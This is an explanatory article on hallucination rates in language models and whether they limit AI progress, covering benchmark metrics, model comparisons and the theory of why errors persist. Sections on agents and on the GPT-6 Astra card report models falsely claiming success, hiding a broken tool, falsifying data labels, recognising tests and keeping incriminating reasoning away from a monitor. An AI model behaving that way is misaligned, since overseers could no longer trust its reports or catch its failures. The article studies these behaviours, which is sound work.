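# Are Factual Errors in Language Models a Bottleneck on AI Progress?

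## What is a factual error rate, and what would make it a bottleneck?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text a word or part of a word at a time, and some of what they write is false. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. These errors have persisted through several generations of models, even as the models improved quickly at other things. Some observers take this as a sign that AI progress is slowing, while others think the errors matter for certain uses but are weak evidence about how fast the field is advancing.

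Language models can solve some research-level physics problems but still sometimes get simple facts wrong. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 such physics problems. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers. The firm therefore keeps only the other 40 in its main index. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, as TRT Haber reported in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

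*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) states the pessimistic inference plainly. It observes that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, came within 4 points of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on a general index, estimates that GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 2 times bigger, and concludes that "actual intelligence has plateaued significantly". It also cites hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2 as further evidence against making models bigger. Whether these rates support that argument depends on what they measure, and the 86% is easy to misread.

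### How a model learns, and where false statements enter

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages in building a model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text provides examples of fluent language but doesn't label statements as true or false. A large model learns to spell correctly because spelling follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. If the date appeared rarely or never in the training text, the model can still complete the sentence with a plausible date.

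Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.5 learn this way to work through a problem before answering. Ideally, post-training would also teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". It only partly succeeds, largely because most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for abstaining.

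In the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each was a hallucination in the full sense because it was specific, plausible and stated without any sign of doubt. If the model had said it didn't know, that would have been an abstention, which any table of results should report separately.

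### Recalling, reading and reporting

The birthday error is a closed-book error because the model answered from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Most well-known hallucination figures, including the 86%, come from closed-book tests.

A grounded error happens when the model has documents or search results to work from and still gets them wrong, for instance when a summary adds something its source does not contain. One of Full Fact's cases is close to this. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took a running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and gave 12,210. Both inputs were genuine and the subtraction was correct, but the running total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer did too, and better memory would not have prevented the error. The Harvey LAB-AA test checks for grounded errors in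 legal work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes the test's 120 private tasks, in which judges check each memo or schedule against the case documents. Work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also misreport what they did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026).

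There is no strong reason to expect a model to rank the same on all of these measures. A closed-book score depends on how much the model stored and how readily it answers when it stored nothing. Grounded work depends more on finding the right passage and keeping to it. Whether an agent reports a failed job honestly probably depends more on what post-training rewarded when jobs failed. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of one hard closed-book test correctly, but it often abstained when it didn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggested models of its type for work with search tools, where a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Progress also varies by type of error. New models almost never invent academic references, probably the most notorious kind of hallucination, according to an analysis reported by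 *Nature* and described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* (the analysis has not been peer reviewed). Chatbots have still named the wrong prime minister.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Most of the numbers in this dispute, including the 86%, come from AA-Omniscience, the test given to Haiku. Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

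A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions with short, exact answers, and then filtered and revised the questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the question was about the source rather than the subject. The designers also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough.

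Only a specialist should be able to answer these questions, which were chosen partly because models struggle with them, and the models must answer without search. A model that gets a third of them wrong would therefore get a smaller share of ordinary questions wrong.

Before each question, the instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of replies with each of these grades, in that order, and $N = c + p + i + a$ for the total. The measures are then

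$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{Overall error rate} = \frac{i}{N}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}$$

Accuracy and the overall error rate are shares of all questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The AA-Omniscience Index is correct answers minus incorrect ones on a scale from -100 to 100, with abstentions and partial answers counting as zero.

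### The 86% figure, worked through

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy of any model at 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The second number applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right:

$$0.43 \times 0.86 \approx 0.37$$

So GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrong, and the index is 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the published score. Out of 6,000 questions, the model got roughly 3,420 right and 2,220 wrong, and it skipped or only partly answered the other 360.

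Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* wrongly reported that GPT-5.5 produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure comes from dividing 86% by 57%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

The index and the hallucination rate $h$ also determine accuracy, which is $(\text{Index}/100 + h)/(1 + h)$. This formula gives the missing values for GPT-5.5's two main rivals at the time. Values with a tilde are calculated from the published figures.

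| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Overall error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | ~37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ~55% | 50% | ~22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ~46% | 36% | ~20% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 and the Gemini model had about the same amount of factual knowledge, but they differed on the questions they could not answer, where GPT-5.5 hardly ever abstained. This fault matters to anyone who wants to rely on unchecked answers, but it is rather different from a lack of knowledge.

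The ranking depends on the price of a mistake, too. The index charges one point for a wrong answer, as much as it pays for a right one. Jackson and colleagues mention half a point as a possible alternative, and at that price GPT-5.5 would score about 38 and move ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at about 36. They acknowledge another oddity: a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their first round. (No real model came close to doing this.)

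### Equal errors, unequal rates

Two invented models show how far the measures can drift apart. Give each of them 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% | 30 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30% | 33% | -20 |

Both models give the user 30 false answers. Model A knows six times as much, yet its hallucination rate is more than twice as high, because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and A has fewer of those. Now suppose that A is B's successor, and that the developer's only change was to teach it 50 facts on which B used to abstain. The hallucination rate has risen from 33% to 75% with no additional wrong answers. A trend in this rate can therefore differ in direction from the trend in the number of falsehoods.

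The lowest rates can be just as misleading, because a model can reach a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model that is tiny by current standards, as having the lowest rate on the original question set, at 1%.

The term "hallucination rate" also has more than one definition. OpenAI ran two of its models on SimpleQA, its own set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. OpenAI treats the error rate as the "rate of hallucination", which makes it 26% for the newer model and 75% for o4-mini. The AA-Omniscience formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, which gives 26 out of 78, or 33%, for the newer model and 99% for o4-mini.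 Both definitions are defensible, but a rate calculated with one can't be meaningfully compared to a rate calculated with the other.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the question set, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others, and renamed the index the Net Score. It warns against comparing scores across versions. The following month Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with a score of 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took that score to mean that even the best models are "a far cry from being consistently reliable" at recall. But Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and working backwards as before gives about 59% right, 5% wrong and 36% skipped or partly answered, so most of the gap between its score and 100 comes from missing knowledge. The article's headline also called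 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for another Gemini model, Argon.

### Four things "bottleneck" can mean

A bottleneck is a factor that limits overall progress, so improving it would speed up the whole. Errors can persist without being a bottleneck. GPT-5.5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index while its hallucination rate was 86%. The claim that factual errors are a bottleneck has at least four versions, which differ in what the errors are said to hold back and need different evidence.

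One claim is that factual errors limit further progress in training. Models already help produce the material that developers learn from: GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions, a Gemini model graded the first round of answers, and a ChatGPT classifier grades SimpleQA. If developers train on text or grades produced by models, one model's falsehoods can pass into the next. This would be a bottleneck only if such unchecked material drove a large share of improvement and cleaning it up made improvement faster. The claim looks weakest where a procedure exists to check outputs. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming and system-administration tasks, a solution must pass every test, even if the model has reported that it works. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) draws a related distinction between facts, which a model should never make up, and coding, where an attempt that might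 fail can still be useful. The claim would be stronger in history or medicine, where checking is slow.

Another version of the claim is that factual errors limit the length of the tasks an agent can finish. A false belief at an early step can ruin the later steps that depend on it. This is a bottleneck only if agents mostly fail to notice and repair such errors, and if the errors cause a good part of the failures on long tasks. Closed-book error rates are weak evidence here, since an agent can usually look things up. They still matter somewhat, because a model has to know enough to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" when a question about MCP plainly refers to the Model Context Protocol. An agent's false reports about its own work seem more worrying. If it announces success on a job it has not done, it stops working, and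 the person in charge has no reason to step in.

The most familiar version of the bottleneck claim is commercial. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* called the reduction in errors since ChatGPT "woefully inadequate" for serious workflows across the economy. For errors to be a bottleneck in this sense, checking a model's work, plus the damage from errors that slip through, must cost buyers more than the work is worth, and fewer errors must release spending that lower prices or better skills would not. The cost of checking can matter more than the error rate. If a legal memo saves four hours and a lawyer can verify it in one, the firm gains even when the memo often needs correction. If the only way to verify it is to repeat the research, the firm gains nothing until errors are rare enough that it can skip the check. An abstention also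 harms a law firm less than a false citation does, so the index's one-for-one exchange rate is probably wrong for law firms.

Finally, errors might limit the reliability of forecasts. Forecasters extend past trends in benchmark scores, and those trends could be a poor guide to what systems will accomplish in practice if the benchmarks leave out the errors that matter there. There is some evidence of this omission, since Jackson and colleagues found that a high score on the Intelligence Index did not reliably go with strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. The omission is now smaller, because the current edition of the index gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. But errors limit forecasts only if adding error rates to the usual trends would improve predictions of later capabilities or adoption.

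## Have error rates fallen as models improved?

Error rates have fallen on most measures, but unevenly. The best scores on hard closed-book questions rose steeply between late 2025 and late 2026. OpenAI found that, with browsing on, GPT-5's thinking version made about a third as many false claims as the older o3. But models that write code still invent software packages about as often as the best model of 2024 did, and the best-known figures on document summaries show no trend.

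Many published comparisons of error rates between older and newer models are unreliable. Two error rates are comparable only if they come from the same questions, graded in the same way, and even then the newer model may have been given more reasoning time.

### Closed-book questions

The best series of comparable scores comes from AA-Omniscience, whose index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and only two other models scored above zero. In their March 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 14. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. These scores all come from the original 6,000 questions, so the best score rose by about 39 points in ten months. But fewer than 20 of the more than 200 models and settings in the March results scored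 above zero.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 is not directly comparable with these scores because it comes from version 1.1, on which most models score lower, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, scoring 43 on the old questions and 46 on the new ones. It allows a rough comparison, since it was one point behind Astra on the old questions and is 8 points behind Carbon on the new ones. Carbon is therefore probably a further improvement on Astra, though by how much is unclear.

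Fable and Carbon also got their scores in different ways. Fable answers 68% of the new questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and gets about 22% wrong. Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, a user of Fable would receive about 9 more correct answers and 17 more false ones than a user of Carbon.

The index can rise from one model to the next because the newer model knows more or because it makes fewer false statements, and only the second means that errors have fallen. The table shows the two separately for a series of OpenAI models on the original questions.

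| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20% | 30% | -11 |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | -15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | -8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | -1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest) | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | at most 65% | at most ~21% | 44 |

The last row gives upper limits. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries in September, and the third scored 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. With an index of 44, it could have gotten at most about 21% wrong.

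Accuracy rose fairly steadily along this line, while the number of wrong answers rose, fell, rose and fell again. GPT-4o got a fifth of the questions right, but it abstained or answered partially on half of them. The reasoning models that followed attempted nearly every question. GPT-5.5 came out about seventeen months after that version of GPT-4o and got almost three times as many questions right, but it also gave more wrong answers. As late as spring 2026, someone counting only false statements could therefore have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress. Astra is the first model in the table to give both more right answers and fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o.

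Some of the rise and fall in error rates comes from the models' reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 got 45% wrong at "xhigh", the setting where it reasons longest, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38% right and 38% wrong. The extra reasoning at xhigh raised accuracy by 6 points and the error rate by 7, so about half of the apparent regression from GPT-5.1 disappears at medium effort.

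Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53% of questions wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22% wrong. More than half of that fall came between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28%, 22% and 32% wrong, and each got almost exactly as many questions right as wrong. Sonnet 4.6 got more right than wrong, at 40% and 28%.

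Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower than on the questions Artificial Analysis keeps private. This comparison doesn't rule out that developers have trained models to abstain mainly when the instructions encourage it, as they do in this test. Ordinary users rarely write such instructions.

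Hallucination rates vary widely between models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates on AA-Omniscience for 26 models, from 22% for a test version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. These figures are a snapshot, so they don't show whether rates have fallen. Models with similar hallucination rates can also make very different numbers of errors, because the rate excludes questions answered correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 92%, close to gpt-oss-20B's, but it answered 54% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-20B only 16%, so their overall error rates were about 42% and 79%.

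Stanford HAI's chapter summary puts this range beside a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%, as if both came from one test. The fall comes from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions on whether a model can tell what someone knows from what they merely believe. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true beliefs and 64.4% when the user held a false one. KaBLE also allows a comparison over time, with GPT-4o's release in May 2024 dividing older models from newer ones. When the user held a false belief, average accuracy rose from 52.5% for older models to 62.6% for newer ones. When a third person held the false belief, it rose from 79% to 95%. Models have improved at both, but they still do much worse when the user is the one who is mistaken.

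### Answers with browsing

People often use chatbots with search available, and the closest published measurement of errors in everyday use comes from OpenAI. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company compared four models on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. It found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's factual claims were incorrect, as were 12.7% of o3's, 9.6% of those from GPT-5's fast version and 4.5% of those from its thinking version. The share of responses with at least one major error fell further, from 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for GPT-5 thinking.

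A model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims, so OpenAI also counted correct claims per response. o3 made 7.7 and GPT-5 thinking made 7.2, a small drop compared with the fall in errors. If every claim counts as either correct or incorrect, o3 made about 1.1 false claims per response and GPT-5 thinking made about 0.3. The improvement in GPT-5's fast version is harder to interpret, because it made only 5.9 correct claims per response, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

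The same models improved less on closed-book questions, where wrong answers fell from 54% for o3 to 49% for GPT-5. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that GPT-5 got better mainly at finding and using sources, or at keeping to what it had found, and much less at recognising the limits of its memory.

OpenAI later published results from a different test, so they can't be added to the series. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company collected de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It reran them with Astra and recorded whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the fastest settings with the least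 reasoning.

The absolute error rates in this test do not describe ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. The company picked conversations in which a model had already failed, so the rates will be much higher than in everyday traffic. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so plausible mistakes in unfamiliar subjects are likely to be missing from the sample.

The comparison between models can also be biased toward the newer one. Suppose that an old and a new model each get one answer in ten wrong, but on unrelated questions. If users flag the old model's errors and a tester reruns only those questions, the old model will repeat many of its mistakes, while the new one will get only about a tenth wrong. The new model will look far better even though the two are equally accurate. How much this favors Astra depends on how many of the flagged errors were made by Sol, which OpenAI does not report.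 The measure of repeated errors is the more vulnerable of the two to this bias, since almost any change of model would lower it.

### False reports about the model's own work

The Astra card also covers how often models misreport their own work, the kind of error that matters most for agents. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, such as a claim to have run a check that never ran. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the task called for a search but the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. A few months earlier, however, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 claimed success on an impossible task far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The tests differ, so the results can't be read as a trend, but they show that a single release can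 make models more or less honest about failed work.

In a larger test that was closer to normal work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next step, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. That model flagged 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol at the two lowest levels of severity, where overstated confidence and overclaimed success usually fall. These levels also include other faults, but OpenAI lists deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that declined.

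I'd put less weight on this result than the size of the sample invites.

The monitor judged each case by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Some of the decline could therefore come from the monitor catching fewer cases. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%, but Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

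### Invented software packages

The rate of one kind of error has hardly changed among the best models. Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries, and models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Checking for this closed-book error is unusually clear-cut, because the name is either in the registry or not. The error is also a security risk, because an attacker who registers a name the model invented can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice.

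Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for invented package names. These made up 3.59% of package mentions for the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, and averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The roughly 40,000 prompts were split evenly between Python and JavaScript. About half were real questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half. Each model answered each prompt once, giving 199,840 answers. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live package registries, using two methods on two days, and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

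| Model | Invented names, share of mentions | Prompts refused | Answers with an invented name | Same, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | ~2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | ~3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | ~3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | ~2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | ~3.1% |

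Refusals, which here include answers without usable code, change the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate per answer, largely because it produced no code for almost a third of the prompts. The last column divides by only the prompts each model answered, which removes that advantage and puts Haiku first. This correction is imperfect because the prompts GPT-5.4-mini refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

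The best 2026 result, 3.63%, is close to the best 2024 result, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but stricter checking lowered the newer figures. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used fixed lists of packages, as Spracklen and colleagues had, and counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. Fixing such mistakes cut every model's rate by about a fifth. With the earlier method, which allows a fairer comparison with the 2024 result, the five models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%, so the best of them was probably somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, and if they were included in training data, the new rates are too low.

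However, Churilov did not test the strongest systems of 2026. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models. To save money, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, and he left extended thinking off for both Claude models. None of the five models could look up package names, as a coding agent can. Judging by DeepSeek V3.2, open models did improve a great deal. Its rate was 4.80%, compared with an average of 21.7% for the open models of 2024. The results support only the conclusion that two years of development did not lower the best rate for models that write package names from memory.

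All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages carried malware.

### Summaries of documents

Grounded errors have shown the least improvement over time. Vectara, a company that sells search and answering tools, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise news articles and a second model checks each summary for claims the article does not support. In Stanford HAI's 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, the 15 best models had error rates of 1.8% to 5.4%, and only three were below 4%. A year earlier, the range for the top models was 1.3% to 2.9%.

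The worse scores don't show that models got worse. Adding new models to a leaderboard can't worsen its top 15, so the scores could get worse only if Vectara removed older entries or changed the test or the way it scores summaries. Stanford HAI notes that the two lists cover different models. The 2026 list also includes few flagship models. First place went to a 32-billion-parameter model from Ant Group, and Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, both from late 2024, were in the top four. A reliable trend would require testing old and new models on the same articles with the same scoring, and these two snapshots don't provide that.

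### How far to trust the developers' own tests

Much of the evidence of improvement above comes from OpenAI, which chose the conversations, graded the answers and sells the models. Outsiders can't rerun tests on private ChatGPT conversations, but they can check whether independent tests also show improvement, and so far those tests mostly do. Astra's improvement on flagged conversations is consistent with its score of 44 on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.5 scored 20. The support is weaker for GPT-5, which improved much less on the independent test than on OpenAI's own.

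The size of a reported change in error rates is less reliable than its direction. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. Nearly three weeks after Astra's release, it also revised the model's scores on a health test because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Developers also choose which results to publish, and a company that can pick a new factuality test for each release can nearly always find one that shows progress. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report the same few capability tests, but most entries in its table of safety and responsibility tests, which include the factual test SimpleQA, were empty.

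Independent work has errors too, as Churilov's correction of a fifth shows. The difference is that Churilov published the old figures, the new ones and the reason for each change, so readers can see how the correction affected the conclusion.

The table sets out the main comparisons, including those that can't support a trend.

| Measure | Period or models | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
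| Best AA-Omniscience Index, original questions | November 2025 to September 2026 | 4.8 to 44 | Artificial Analysis |
| Closed-book wrong answers, OpenAI models | GPT-4o to o3 to GPT-6 Astra | 30% to 54% to at most ~21% | Calculated from Artificial Analysis |
| Incorrect claims with browsing | o3 to GPT-5 thinking | 12.7% to 4.5% | OpenAI |
| Errors in conversations that users had flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Down, but the sample may favour the newer model | OpenAI |
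| Misleading reports on coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Down to a quarter, on tasks chosen to provoke them | OpenAI |
| Invented packages, best model | 2024 to April 2026 | 3.59% to 3.63% of mentions, with stricter checking in 2026 | Spracklen and colleagues; Churilov |
| Invented packages, open models | 2024 to April 2026 | 21.7% on average to 4.80% for one leading model | Spracklen and colleagues; Churilov |
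| Unsupported claims in summaries, top models | 2025 to 2026 | 1.3–2.9% to 1.8–5.4%, not comparable | Vectara, as reported by Stanford HAI |

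## Why do models still state falsehoods, and can the rate reach zero?

Pretraining leads a model to state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. OpenAI's September 2025 paper, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, proves this for an idealised setting. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds experiments on the paper's other theme, tests that reward guessing. The proof covers only models that have had no further training after pretraining, and even those could avoid errors by declining to answer.

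### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof rests on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. It divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

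Now imagine a sorting exercise called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, the other half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can do this exercise if one simply accepts the texts to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of examples that this procedure mislabels. Then, for every model,

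$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$, a weak measure of calibration, compares the total probability that the model gives the accepted texts with their total probability in the source of the training text.

The factor of two arises because an error that the procedure accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the exercise, while the model produces it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the procedure instead rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability has to stay among the rejected texts. The valid texts there can hold a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

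For example, suppose that a person's birthday never appeared in training and that the model always names a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information about which is correct, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects all 365 dates. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the true date, which makes up half of the exercise, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta$ equal to 0, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

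Adding abstentions to the training text reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose people who write about a birthday give the date half the time and otherwise admit they don't know it. When asked about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text, a model that reproduces this pattern will output "I don't know" half the time and an invented date the other half.

The bound is informative only when possible errors greatly outnumber valid answers, as they do for dates, and $\delta$ is small. For a yes-or-no question, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound (the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice). Standard pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too little probability overall, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally find that improvement.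 The bound also assumes error-free training text, which favors the model because real text contains mistakes that a model can learn and repeat.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the same reasoning gives a number that one could in principle measure. Call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

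$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, or 364 for birthdays.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 mentions of a birthday in the training data concern a few celebrities, and the other 20 concern people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%, and Kalai and colleagues would expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Their reasoning uses an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample seen only once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. About a fifth of future questions will therefore concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the model has to guess those dates, even if it can recall every birthday it saw once.

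The 20% is a rounded figure for very large datasets. With a billion examples, the correction terms lower it by about one percentage point, but with a million they lower it by more than twelve, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated learning method gets the error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the estimate is close to the best possible for a calibrated model.

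Many well-known errors fall outside this bound. Country capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, on personal pages, in indexes and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala pointed out in 2023 that pretraining gave no statistical reason to invent such references and that better architectures or training might stop it. The newest models have almost stopped inventing them, which fits that prediction. Models still invent software packages, but the same reasoning probably applies there, since most commonly used packages appear many times in training text and a public registry lists them all.

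Some errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", according to OpenAI. Models read text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. More facts would not have fixed this error, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, counted correctly by taking extra steps to spell the word out.

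### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about the missing birthdays. But on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing.

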